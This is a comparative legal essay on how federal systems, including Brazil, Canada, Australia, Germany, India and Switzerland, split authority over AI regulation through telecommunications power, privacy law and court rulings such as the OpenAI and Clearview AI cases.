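Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill with four senators recorded as opposed and sent it to the lower house three months later, in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). That May, the lower house set up a special committee and chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, to draft the committee's version. He was still writing his report in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). The bill was still in the lower house in October, so the Senate's text remains the only version that either house has approved.

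The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), calls its contents "general rules of a national character". That wording favours the states, because it suggests they can add to the rules under Article 24. An earlier proposal, Bill 21/2020, would have declared that only the national level could legislate on AI, as Senator Eduardo Gomes noted in his report on the bills. The Senate shelved that proposal on the day it passed Bill 2338. An ordinary statute could not have taken away powers the constitution gives the states, but the declaration would have made it harder for them to invoke the presumption.

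The bill gives the states a smaller role in enforcement. It would create a national system of regulators led by the data protection authority (ANPD), which would issue general rules, while sector regulators would write specific ones. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, points out that the bill defines the sector regulators as federal bodies. The ANPD would regulate AI in sectors that have no such regulator.

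Palma leaves most of the federal question aside but notes that the bill sets no regional limit on this fallback role, which could cause trouble. For example, Brazil's constitution gives the states control of piped gas distribution, and state agencies regulate it. Read literally, the bill would let the ANPD regulate a gas company's AI because the company's usual regulator is not a federal body.

In December 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a companion bill that would redesign the system (Marques Junior, 2025). The bill would create a council of up to five ministries and the ANPD to set national AI policy, and would let the federal executive choose which sector regulators join the system. Its articles on membership reserve no place for states or municipalities.

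The companion bill does let the ANPD ask any public body that uses a high-risk AI system, including state and municipal bodies, what data the developers trained it on, and then issue recommendations. But the ANPD's duty to monitor minimum transparency standards applies only to federal bodies, so it would not cover a state police force using facial recognition.

The "general rules" wording and this system of regulators leave unclear what would happen to Goiás's AI law or to a state ban on companion chatbots. Ribeiro could resolve much of this by adding a clause listing the subjects on which states may be stricter. Without one, the Supreme Federal Court would probably have to rule on each state law separately.

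## Telecommunications as a field under national control

In all six federations, the national government controls the telephone and data networks, even in Canada, whose constitution predates the telephone. Canadian and Australian judges extended national control to each new technology by treating it as similar to the telegraph. If they treated online AI services the same way, the national parliament in either country could regulate chatbots and credit-scoring software under its communications power. In Canada, the provinces would also lose their authority over those services.

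### Canada: from telephone poles to cable television

Canada's constitution gives the provinces authority over local "works and undertakings", which roughly means businesses and their facilities. But it gives Parliament authority over telegraphs and other undertakings that connect provinces or extend beyond one of them.

The first major case was about whether Bell, a telephone company chartered by Parliament, could put up poles and lay cables in Toronto's streets without the city's consent, which an Ontario statute required. Bell operated only in Ontario at the time but planned to expand into Quebec. In 1905 the Privy Council ruled that this plan was enough to put Bell under Parliament's authority, so Toronto could not stop it from using the streets. The judges also refused to divide authority over Bell by putting local calls under the province and long-distance calls under Parliament. Peter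 Hogg, a constitutional scholar, calls this the "one-undertaking-one-regulator rule" (Hogg, in *Jurisdiction over Telecommunications*).

Quebec then argued that radio receivers, at least, were a provincial matter. In 1932 the Privy Council held that receivers and transmitters were inseparable, since neither is any use alone. It also compared broadcasting to telegraphs, and noted that Canada's international radio agreements required rules for everyone in the country. Five years later, in the Labour Conventions case, the same court refused to let such agreements extend Parliament's powers, so the comparison with telegraphs is the more durable part of the ruling.

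National control then spread from signals to programmes. In 1974 the national regulator let Rogers Cable remove some commercials from the American channels it carried and insert its own promotional messages. Three television stations in Buffalo, New York, challenged the decision. In November 1977, in *Capital Cities*, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Parliament's authority over cable, including its content, because regulating the programmes was inseparable from regulating the business that carried them. In a companion case the court ruled that Quebec could not license cable systems. Three judges dissented in that case because they considered a system with local wires and subscribers a local undertaking.

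Until 1989, the provinces regulated seven of Canada's nine major telephone companies. The case that ended this began when a competitor, CNCP, asked the national regulator, the CRTC, to make Alberta Government Telephones (AGT) connect their networks. Although AGT's equipment and almost all its customers were in Alberta, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the company fell under national authority because Albertans used it to call the rest of the world. But a majority also held that the national statute did not bind AGT, because the province owned it. Alberta had lost its authority over AGT, so for a while nobody regulated the company.

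Parliament closed that gap with a new statute in 1993. A similar gap could open for AI if a court ruled that online AI services fell under Parliament's authority before Parliament had passed a law on them. Provincial protections would then disappear, and nothing would replace them.

### Where to put an antenna

Rogers, a mobile phone company, wanted to build an antenna in Châteauguay, a suburb of Montreal. The city objected on health, aesthetic and planning grounds and suggested another site. After two years of talks, the city placed a "reserve" on Rogers's preferred property, banning all construction there for two years, and later renewed the reserve. Rogers's national licence required it to provide coverage, and evidence in the case showed that moving an antenna by 100 or 200 metres could ruin that coverage.

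In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled for Rogers. Bankes (2016), in *From Telecoms to Pipelines*, explains that the judges gave two different reasons. Seven of them found that the reserve was in substance a decision about where to put an antenna, which only the national level may make, so it was invalid. Justice Gascon accepted that the city was managing its land and protecting its residents. But he held that the reserve could not apply to Rogers because of interjurisdictional immunity, a doctrine that protects the core of an exclusive power from the other level's valid laws. The majority agreed that this doctrine would have led to the same result.

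Immunity is stronger than paramountcy because it does not require a conflict between two statutes. The majority also rejected an argument based on co-operation between governments, writing that this principle "can neither override nor modify the division of powers itself". A company must still consult the city about an antenna, but the national minister makes the final decision.

Cities did better in a 2025 case about 5G antennas. Older mobile networks used about 13,000 large towers across Canada, while complete 5G coverage will need an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 small antennas, many of them on city lamp posts and bus shelters. The Telecommunications Act lets the CRTC set the terms when a company and a city cannot agree on access for a "transmission line", and several companies argued that this term included the small antennas. In *Telus Communications Inc. v. Federation of Canadian Municipalities*,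 seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, because the words suggest a wire or cable and Parliament had used a broader term elsewhere in the Act. Two dissenters thought Parliament had left the term open so that it could cover new technology.

As a result, companies have to negotiate with each city for access to its lamp posts. The court was interpreting a statute, so Parliament could give the CRTC the missing power by amending a few words. The Federation of Canadian Municipalities (2025) therefore overstated the ruling when it welcomed it as upholding local jurisdiction.

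### Australia and Germany

Australia's High Court had to decide whether radio was "like" the post, telegraph and telephone, and so fell under the national communications power. In 1935 Dulcie Williams, prosecuted for keeping a radio without a licence, argued that broadcasting was not "like" a telephone because a listener cannot answer back. The court rejected her argument five to one. Justice Dixon, dissenting, thought that the listed services all let people communicate with each other, while radio sent entertainment to anyone who tuned in. In 1965 the court applied the majority's broader reading to television, in a dispute over land that the national government had taken for studios in Melbourne.

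Australia's federal power over telecommunications is concurrent, so the states keep some control. For example, mobile companies can install many small facilities without state planning approval but usually need it for a new tower.

In 1960 Konrad Adenauer's government set up a company to run a second German television channel, and the national government ended up as its only owner. Several Länder challenged this, and in February 1961 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the national power over telecommunications covered only the technical side of transmission, such as frequencies and transmitters. The Länder had authority over programmes and the organisations that make them. The court also held that a broadcaster under government control violated the freedom of broadcasting.

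Adenauer's channel never went on air. The Länder founded a second channel, ZDF, by treaty that same year. They still supervise broadcasters, including the broadcasters' use of AI. The German and Canadian courts considered much the same technology but reached opposite conclusions about whether control of the signal includes control of the content.

### Consumer rules in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has usually protected Congress's power over telecommunications from the states. In 2011 it struck down a law in the state of Amapá that barred telephone companies from charging a basic monthly fee. The law helped consumers, but it changed the price of a service that the national government licenses and regulates. In 2020 the court rejected a São Paulo law that limited where companies could put mobile antennas and how strongly the antennas could transmit.

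In 2019, the court upheld a Rio de Janeiro law that required companies to tell people in advance who was coming to their home to make a repair, so that customers would not let in an impostor. Associations of telephone companies had argued that the law was telecommunications law. The court treated it as consumer protection because it did not change the network or the terms of the telephone service.

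A state rule requiring online companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot looks more like the Rio law than the Amapá one, but courts would probably strike down a state rule on how the chatbot's servers must handle traffic.

### Internet shutdowns in India

India's constitution gives the Union exclusive power to legislate on communications, yet state officials regularly switch off the internet. They can do so under a Union statute, the Telecommunications Act 2023, which replaced a telegraph law of 1885 and allows the Union or a state government to suspend services in a public emergency or for public safety.

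Under rules from November 2024, the order must normally come from the home secretary, the senior civil servant in charge of the Union's or the state's home department. In an emergency a lower-ranking official can issue it, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. An order can last up to 15 days. The government must publish it with reasons, as the Supreme Court had already required in a 2020 case about Kashmir. A committee made up entirely of that government's own senior officials must review the order within five days.

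The digital rights group Access Now counted at least 313 internet shutdowns worldwide in 2025, the most it has recorded (*One region, half the world's shutdowns*, 2026). India had 65 of them (Aryan, *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*, 2026). That was India's lowest figure since 2017, and the shutdowns affected 12 states and territories (PWOnlyIAS, *Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, 2026). The count draws partly on news reports and personal accounts, so it may miss some short local shutdowns.

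State governments did not order all of these shutdowns. *#DataViz* (Jadhav, 2026) counts 935 since 2012, nearly half of them in Jammu and Kashmir, which has been a Union territory since 2019, with its police under the Union's control. The Union also controls the police in Delhi. In July 2026 its Home Ministry suspended mobile internet for eight hours around a student protest there (IANS, *Home Ministry orders suspension of mobile internet services near Jantar Mantar*, 2026). Three days earlier, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, had complained that the government had not published its order for a previous shutdown at the same protest (Hindustan Times, *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar*, 2026). In October a petition asked the Supreme Court to examine another shutdown, which covered a four-kilometre radius in central Delhi (Thapliyal, *PIL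 In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*, 2026).

An Indian state can cut off every online AI service in a district for two weeks, although it could not pass its own law on how the network operates. The Union parliament gave states this shutdown power and could take it back.

### Is an online AI service a form of communication?

Canada is the best test of this argument because its courts have extended national control furthest. A chatbot company can provide the same service to every province from one data centre. Brideau and Brosseau note that a communications business, unlike most transport companies, can provide a service across borders from a fixed point. If the company counted as an interprovincial undertaking, Parliament would also have authority over its local business under the rule from the Bell case. Under *Capital Cities*, Parliament might then also be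 able to regulate what the chatbot tells its users.

The main argument against using the telecommunications power to regulate AI is that it covers carriage, the transmission of messages, and most of what an AI system does is not transmission. If a credit union in Saskatchewan uses online software to decide who gets a loan, the application travels over a network that Parliament regulates, but a refusal is a decision about credit, as it would be if a manager phoned the applicant. Provinces regulate most credit unions, and the use of telephones has never changed that.

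The word "undertaking" also poses a problem. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that a national undertaking must have "the facilities to exceed provincial limitations and provincial boundaries" (openparliament.ca, 2022). A software company that rents its servers and buys its internet connection may have no such facilities of its own.

The closest ruling concerns a 2016 Quebec law that required internet providers to block gambling sites on a list drawn up by Loto-Québec, the province's own lottery company. The province called this consumer protection, but according to Fasken's *Québec Court of Appeal Strikes Down Provincial Site-blocking Law* (2021), government reports and the legislative debate had concentrated on raising revenue. Blocking the sites only in Quebec might also have been impossible, because the providers' networks cross provincial borders. In May 2021 the Quebec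 Court of Appeal struck the law down, holding that Parliament's exclusive power over telecommunications extends to internet signals. Quebec asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, but the ruling still stands.

The judges limited their ruling by distinguishing the internet as a means of communication, which is national, from the content and transactions on it, which may be provincial, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *A Province Cannot Compel Internet Service Providers to Block Access to Websites*. They gave online contracts and defamation as examples of what might stay provincial. These remarks were not necessary to the result, so they do not bind later courts, but they fit the way provinces already regulate online business. The loan decision, the scoring of job applicants and the ranking of hospital patients all fall on the provincial side of that line.

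Companion chatbots are harder to classify because conversation is the product. They resemble broadcasting because one company sends words to a large audience across the country. But each user gets a different text, and the user's contract with the company is the kind that provinces regulate. Parliament has a respectable argument that it can regulate these chatbots as communications, but it would have a much weaker argument that the provinces can't regulate them at all.

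Even if provinces win that argument, the gambling case limits how they can enforce their AI laws. Suppose a province bans companion chatbots for under-16s and a foreign company ignores the ban. The province can fine the company, but it cannot order internet providers to block the chatbot, because national law requires providers to get the CRTC's approval before blocking a site. The Federal Court of Appeal has made an exception for court orders against copyright infringement, but that exception rests on a national statute. It is unclear whether a court could also order blocking to enforce a provincial AI law.

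What happens to the states if the argument succeeds depends on the country.

| Federation | National power over communications | If online AI services fell under it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Exclusive | Provincial rules aimed at those services would be invalid, even with no national law |
| Australia | Concurrent | State rules would stand unless they conflicted with national law |
| India | Exclusive | A state rule would have to be mainly about another subject, such as public health |
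| Brazil | Exclusive | State rules would mostly fail, though some consumer protections might survive |
| Germany | Exclusive, but limited to technical transmission | Little would change for content, because the power does not cover it |
| Switzerland | National for both telecommunications and broadcasting | Cantons would keep what national law left to them |

The argument is most likely to succeed, and would harm the states least, in Australia, where a law needs only a real connection to a listed power. A Canadian judge who accepted it would remove much of the provinces' authority over ordinary business, which is a strong reason to expect a narrow ruling.

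### What national control gained and what it cost

Radio needs a single authority more than most technologies do, because nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and somebody has to assign frequencies across provincial borders. National control also gave each country one set of technical standards, so a phone bought in one state would work in the next.

National control also helped competition. Hogg, who had been one of AGT's lawyers, thought that provincial regulators tended to protect local monopolies while national ones favoured competition. He predicted that the 1989 ruling would lead to competition in long-distance calls if Parliament put AGT under the CRTC. The CRTC opened most of the long-distance market in 1992.

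The case for a single regulator is weaker for AI than for radio, at least for deployment. Quebec's rules on automated decisions do not interfere with Ontario's the way one radio transmitter can interfere with another. Different rules can still raise a company's costs, but that is a weaker reason than interference to take authority away from the provinces. The comparison with radio works better for frontier models, whose dangers cross provincial borders.

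National control of telecommunications has limited local governments' power over land and sometimes reduced their revenue. In 2017 the Superior Court of Quebec struck down municipal by-laws on the planning, construction and siting of telecommunications networks, according to Mondaq (2017). In 2004 Australia's High Court stopped councils in Victoria and New South Wales from charging telecommunications companies for cables on public land, because a national statute banned charges that discriminated against those companies. In 2022 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that towns could not charge a fee for inspecting the operation of mobile towers.

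Swiss municipalities have kept more control. They can use zoning to steer mobile masts away from housing if companies can still provide good coverage, but they cannot set radiation limits stricter than the national ones.

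## Data protection under parallel, shared and national laws

In Canada, a national regulator oversees a telephone company's network, but a provincial regulator oversees how a shop in Vancouver or Montreal handles customers' personal information. Privacy law affects AI in two main ways. It limits which personal information a company can use to train a model, and in some places it gives people rights when software makes a decision about them. The six federations divide authority over privacy quite differently, and Canada's division has already led four regulators to different conclusions about ChatGPT.

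### Canada's substantial similarity test

Canada's Parliament used its power over trade to pass a privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), in 2000. Since 2004 the statute has covered commercial activity across the country, even by a business that never leaves its own province. Because this was a bold use of the trade power, Parliament let the national cabinet exempt businesses in a province whose privacy law it finds substantially similar to PIPEDA. The provincial law then applies instead. The cabinet recognized Quebec's law as substantially similar in 2003, and Alberta's and British Columbia's in 2004. A few other provinces have an exemption for health information only.

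To qualify under a policy the national government published in 2002, a provincial law must protect privacy to a standard equivalent to PIPEDA's, limit the use of personal information to appropriate purposes, and provide for an independent regulator with power to investigate. It does not have to copy PIPEDA. A commissioner appointed by the province then enforces the law, as the law firm Torkin Manes explains in its publication *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

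This is the reverse of paramountcy, since the provincial law displaces the national one, though only in part. PIPEDA still covers banks, airlines and telephone companies everywhere, along with personal information that crosses a provincial or national border in the course of business. A foreign AI company that collects information about people in Vancouver can therefore fall under both laws.

The other provinces rely on PIPEDA, which protects employees and job applicants only in industries that Parliament regulates, such as banking. If an Ontario restaurant uses software to score job applicants, generally no privacy statute limits what it does with their CVs. The laws of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia do cover employees.

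### Quebec's right to an explanation

Quebec rewrote its privacy law in 2021 with a statute known as Law 25. Section 12.1 of the revised law, in force since September 2023, applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing".

Suppose a shop in Montreal uses software that rejects a job applicant before any employee has seen her CV. By the time it tells her she has been rejected, the shop must also tell her that the decision was automated. If she asks, it must tell her which personal information the software used, the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it, and that she can have errors in that information corrected. She must be able to put her case to an employee who can review the decision, though the employee does not have to change it. A shop that ignores these duties risks a penalty of up to $10 million or two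 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The word "exclusively" weakens section 12.1, because if a recruiter glances at the score before rejecting the applicant, the shop can argue that a human made the decision and that the section does not apply. Ontario's rule on job advertisements covers software that only helps a recruiter, but gives applicants no right to an explanation. British Columbia's and Alberta's privacy laws have no specific rule on automated decisions, although people there can ask to see the information a business holds about them.

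### The ChatGPT investigation

In April 2023 someone complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed personal information without consent. The next month, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta announced a joint investigation, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). They pooled their staff and evidence, but each applied its own law. When they published their findings on 6 May 2026, OpenAI had already retired both models they had examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

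More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from crawling publicly accessible websites, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The sources included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and some users are children. All four regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but they agreed that OpenAI had collected far more personal information from the web than it needed, with too few safeguards at the time.

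OpenAI also trained its models on users' conversations. The regulators objected to how the company had obtained permission, but not to the training itself, partly because OpenAI first separated the conversations from users' accounts and filtered out some identifying details.

OpenAI argued that it had implied consent, which is agreement inferred from the circumstances. The national, Alberta and British Columbia regulators rejected this for both web pages and conversations. They held that a company generally needs express consent if the information is likely to be sensitive or people would not reasonably expect it to be used that way. When OpenAI trained these models, hardly anyone who had posted on a forum could have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post.

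Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, approached consent differently because Quebec's law puts more weight on what a company tells people. It found that OpenAI had not documented how it informed people whose information it took from the web, or how it obtained their consent where the law required it. It also found that OpenAI had given enough information about its use of conversations to people with an account or the mobile app, but not to people using the free web version. ChatGPT's default setting should have kept conversations out of training, the regulator found, because Quebec's law requires the most protective setting by default.

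The investigation also covered requests to see or remove personal information. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared in the training data, because OpenAI would not release more unless it could verify that the information was about that person. OpenAI said it could not remove a particular fact from a trained model. Instead, it used a blocklist to keep the person's verified details out of ChatGPT's answers and filtered those details out of later training.

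OpenAI changed several of its practices during the investigation. It built a tool that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in web pages and licensed data before training, and it now uses the tool on conversations too. It added a web search to ChatGPT that cites its sources, so users can check what ChatGPT tells them about a person. It also adopted formal rules on how long it keeps personal information, which were unfinished when it released the earlier models.

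In May 2026, OpenAI also promised that within three months, people using ChatGPT without an account would see a notice, before their first message, that the company may review their conversations and train on them. Within six months, it would make its data exports easier to read and test a way to stop ChatGPT from revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. It also has to send the four regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

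### Four regulators, three outcomes

Canadian privacy regulators call a complaint "well-founded" if the company broke the law, and "conditionally resolved" if the changes it has made or promised should fix the problem. All four found this complaint well-founded, but they disagreed on whether OpenAI's changes were enough.

| Regulator | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| National | Conditionally resolved | OpenAI's changes greatly reduce the remaining risk |
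| British Columbia | Unresolved | OpenAI has no consent for scraped data and cannot get it |
| Alberta | Unresolved | Same as British Columbia |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention | Quebec's rules on consent and on keeping data still require more |

Quebec's regulator made no findings on openness or accuracy because Quebec law treats those subjects differently. The *Backgrounder*, a shorter document from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, but adds that the regulator also made its own recommendations on retention.

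Under PIPEDA, how a company must obtain consent depends on how sensitive the information is and what people reasonably expect, both of which can change. The national commissioner found that OpenAI's filter had reduced the sensitive information in the training data. He also found that people now know more about how companies train chatbots, and would learn more once OpenAI published its explanations. Under this approach, a company can fix a consent problem without asking each person for permission.

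Alberta's and British Columbia's statutes are more specific about when a business can treat people as having consented without asking them. It can do so, for example, when a person voluntarily gives it information for an obvious or reasonable purpose, or when it gives notice and the person has a fair chance to refuse. A woman who described her illness on a forum in 2015 did not give that information to OpenAI, and OpenAI never notified her. Masking her name lowers the risk to her but does not amount to consent, so the two commissioners had no flexible wording to interpret.

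One objection to the national approach is that a company can make a practice more acceptable by doing it until everyone has heard of it. The commissioner also relied on the filter, which is the stronger part of his reasoning. No developer could meet the western provinces' approach, since nobody can ask everyone who has ever posted online for permission. Taken literally, it rules out training on ordinary web pages. Yet on 6 May neither commissioner announced an order to take ChatGPT off the market. Both joined the shared recommendations and agreed to help monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

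In *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, British Columbia's commissioner, Michael Harvey (2026), called consent a cornerstone of privacy law that the information age has "warped beyond recognition". He compared someone faced with today's consent forms to a person dropped into the cockpit of a jet with a thick manual. Five months earlier, his office had applied the consent rule strictly because the statute required it, and he wants the legislature to modernise that statute.

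The practical result so far is much the same for users in Calgary and Toronto, because OpenAI made its changes for everyone. OpenAI's legal risk, however, varies by jurisdiction. It has conditional approval under the national law, but regulators in two provinces consider its current models to be in breach. Quebec's regulator is still considering whether to investigate further or issue orders. "Substantially similar" laws can therefore lead to different answers on a question as basic as whether a company may train a model on the open web.

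The investigation was also limited to privacy. The regulators noted that other foreseeable harms, to individuals and to society, were outside their mandate. A model trained only on licensed text that contained no personal information would pass most of these tests, even if it had dangerous abilities.

### Clearview AI and the reach of a province

OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued instead that British Columbia had no authority over it.

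Clearview's crawler copies photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube. The company's software measures each face and turns the measurements into a string of numbers. Customers, mostly police forces and other government agencies, can upload a photograph of a stranger and get back matching pictures with links to the pages where they appeared. Canada's national police, the RCMP, used the service until 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*.

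In 2020 the same four regulators began a joint investigation, and that July Clearview stopped marketing in British Columbia. The regulators reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken all four privacy laws. Clearview confirmed it had left Canada but refused to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces or to delete those it had, and claimed it could not do so.

PIPEDA lets the national commissioner investigate and recommend, but not give binding orders. The provincial regulators can give them. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview to do three things:

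1. Stop offering its service to clients in British Columbia.
2. Make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing the faces of people in the province without their consent.
3. Make "best efforts" to delete the faces it had already collected from them.

Clearview challenged the order and lost in British Columbia's Supreme Court in 2024. It lost again in the Court of Appeal on 18 February 2026. Iyer (2026) wrote for all three judges in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

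A Canadian province can legislate only for matters within the province. To decide whether a provincial law can apply to an outsider, courts ask whether there is a "real and substantial connection" among the province, the subject of the law and the outsider. They also ask whether applying the law would be fair to the outsider and would respect the authority of other governments. The connection does not have to be stronger than another government's, so several governments can have authority over the same conduct.

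Clearview marketed its service in British Columbia before July 2020, and it did not dispute that this was enough to bring it under the province's law. It argued that the law should no longer apply to a company that has left. Justice Iyer disagreed, because a regulator can still make orders about what a company did while it was in the province.

The harder question was whether crawling the web from abroad was enough to bring Clearview under British Columbia's privacy law. Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada ruling on music downloads, which had considered the locations of the content provider, the server and the user. Nobody had shown where the servers were, and Clearview no longer had users in the province. Justice Iyer held that physical location matters much less than it did in 2004. Clearview's business depends on gathering faces worldwide, and the company had said that its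 crawler could not exclude British Columbia. In her view, that made the province essential to the business, not incidental. She added that privacy has almost constitutional importance in Canada, and that Clearview's argument would make any company crawling the web from abroad immune from Canadian privacy law.

Clearview warned that a company would then fall under the province's law as soon as its crawler copied one photograph of one resident. This is the best argument against the ruling, and the court answered it by pointing to the scale of Clearview's database, which had grown from about three billion images in 2017 to 30 billion in 2023. Justice Iyer distinguished this systematic collection from data that a website picks up in passing, but she did not say where the line between them falls.

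Clearview also argued that it did not need consent because the photographs were publicly available. British Columbia's regulations exempt information in a publication such as "a magazine, book or newspaper", and the court found it reasonable to exclude social media, where users create most of the content. This bears directly on training data, because being publicly readable does not exempt a social media post from the consent requirement.

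In May 2025, an Alberta judge upheld the province's order against Clearview because the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the faces. But he also held that Alberta's exemption for publicly available information violated freedom of expression, because it was so narrow that the law would also apply to ordinary search engines. The British Columbia court, by contrast, held that the commissioner did not have to address Clearview's freedom of expression argument, because the wording of the exemption was clear. In Quebec, Clearview had obtained a partial sealing order in March 2025 but no ruling on the merits, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

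The court upheld all three parts of the order. Clearview objected that "best efforts" was too vague to obey. But it had agreed, in a lawsuit, to stop collecting the faces of Illinois residents and to block searches of those it already had. It told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not do the same there, but did not explain why. The court thought it reasonable to require the company to meet with the commissioner and show what it could do.

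On 20 April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. It filed its last written argument on 1 June, and the court had not ruled by 4 June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). No decision appears to have followed, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands for now.

If the Clearview decision continues to stand, a province can apply its privacy law to a foreign company that trains models on the whole web, even one with no customers there. Crawling at that scale is more like Clearview's collection than like a single photograph. A developer could try to distinguish itself by filtering out personal details, because Clearview's whole product was identifying individuals. A provincial commissioner can prevent a company from doing business in the province, but making it delete data on servers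 abroad may require help from a foreign court.

### Bill C-36

In May 2026 the national commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, used the ChatGPT findings to press for a new law. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) said that existing laws apply to AI but need modernising. The following month the national government tabled Bill C-36, its third attempt since 2020 to reform privacy law for business, but the bill has not yet become law.

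Bill C-36 includes duties for automated decisions, which PIPEDA does not specifically address. These duties would matter most in Ontario and the other provinces that have no general privacy law for business. How much they cover depends on how the final text defines an automated decision. The privacy part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in 2025, covered software that helps a human decide as well as software that replaces one. A definition that broad would include decisions by a recruiter who glances at a score, which Quebec's section 12.1 leaves out. But a national duty could not easily apply to an Ontario restaurant's own hiring, because employment there falls under provincial authority.

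The bill would also create a new regulator. For companies such as Clearview, it matters whether a national regulator can give binding orders, as the provincial ones already do. Under PIPEDA, the national commissioner has to go to the Federal Court to force a company to comply, which takes time and leaves people in Halifax or Winnipeg with weaker protection than people in Vancouver.

Bill C-36 keeps the substantial similarity route, so a provincial law can still apply in place of the national one. Quebec should have little trouble qualifying, since Law 25 is recent and already covers automated decisions. Alberta's and British Columbia's statutes date from 2003, and the national cabinet might decide that they no longer qualify when compared with a stronger national law. Businesses in those provinces would then come under national rules unless the legislatures updated their statutes. That risk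 would put pressure on both provinces to raise their standards without requiring them to.

Quebec is the province most likely to object to national privacy legislation. In December 2003 its government asked the Quebec Court of Appeal whether PIPEDA exceeded Parliament's trade power, but the court never ruled, and the question remains unsettled. The Supreme Court of Canada's 2011 securities ruling would help Quebec's case because it stopped Parliament from regulating the everyday business of an industry. Parliament could argue that privacy law covers every industry and that personal information constantly crosses provincial borders. PIPEDA's exemption for provinces with similar laws has given Quebec little practical reason to pursue the challenge, which is a good reason for Parliament to keep it.

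### Germany's eighteen regulators

German regulators all apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so if they reach different outcomes, the reason can't be that their statutes differ on consent. The GDPR has covered companies and most public bodies since 2018. National and state statutes add detail, mainly for the public sector.

Enforcement is far more divided. A national commissioner supervises national public bodies and telecommunications companies. The Länder supervise nearly all other companies and their own public bodies. Bavaria has separate authorities for the public and private sectors, which brings the total to 18, not counting those that churches and some broadcasters run for themselves.

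The 18 regulators meet in the Data Protection Conference (*Datenschutzkonferenz*), which publishes resolutions and guidance so that a company in Munich and one in Hamburg can expect the same answer. In May 2024 it issued guidance for organisations that want to use AI. Its decisions do not bind its members, who have sometimes differed. In July 2024 Hamburg's commissioner argued in a discussion paper that a language model does not contain personal data, even if its training data did. On that view, people can ask a company to correct a chatbot's output about them but have no such right over the model itself. In December the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's regulators meet, took a more cautious position and advised regulators to assess how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from each model.

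The GDPR lets a company train AI on personal data without consent if the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's "legitimate interests". In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted this argument in urgent proceedings and refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A few days later, Hamburg's commissioner dropped the urgent action he had been preparing against Meta so that European regulators could act together. The argument is weaker for copying other companies' websites, because Meta was using posts from its own platforms and let people object. Even so, a German regulator can weigh the interests on each side in cases where British Columbia's has to look for consent.

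The GDPR goes further than Quebec's section 12.1 on automated decisions. Companies may not make decisions that seriously affect people by automated means alone, with a few exceptions such as explicit consent. Even then, they must usually let the person ask for a human to step in. In a German case, a woman whom a lender had turned down complained about her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, and the data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the rule still applies when a bank employee signs off on whatever the score suggests.

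German regulators have less influence over the largest AI companies. When a company has its main European office in another EU country, that country's regulator takes the lead. Several Länder regulators sent OpenAI questions about ChatGPT in 2023. Since February 2024, however, an Irish company has provided the service in Europe, so Ireland's regulator now leads.

The parties that formed Germany's government in 2025 agreed to give the Data Protection Conference a statutory basis. They also want to concentrate supervision of companies in the national commissioner's office. That would give businesses one regulator, but Länder authorities would lose most of their power over private-sector AI.

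### Brazil's 2022 amendment

Brazil has gone furthest towards national control. Congress passed a general data protection law in 2018, but the constitution did not mention the subject, and some states and cities had started to write their own rules. In February 2022, Constitutional Amendment 115 made data protection a fundamental right and gave Congress exclusive power to legislate on it. The national data protection authority (ANPD) enforces the law across the country, including against state bodies.

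In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on its Brazilian users' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform people better and make it easier for them to object. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI took three years, but it was a full inquiry, while the ANPD's order was a provisional measure. Even so, Meta received a single decision that applied throughout Brazil.

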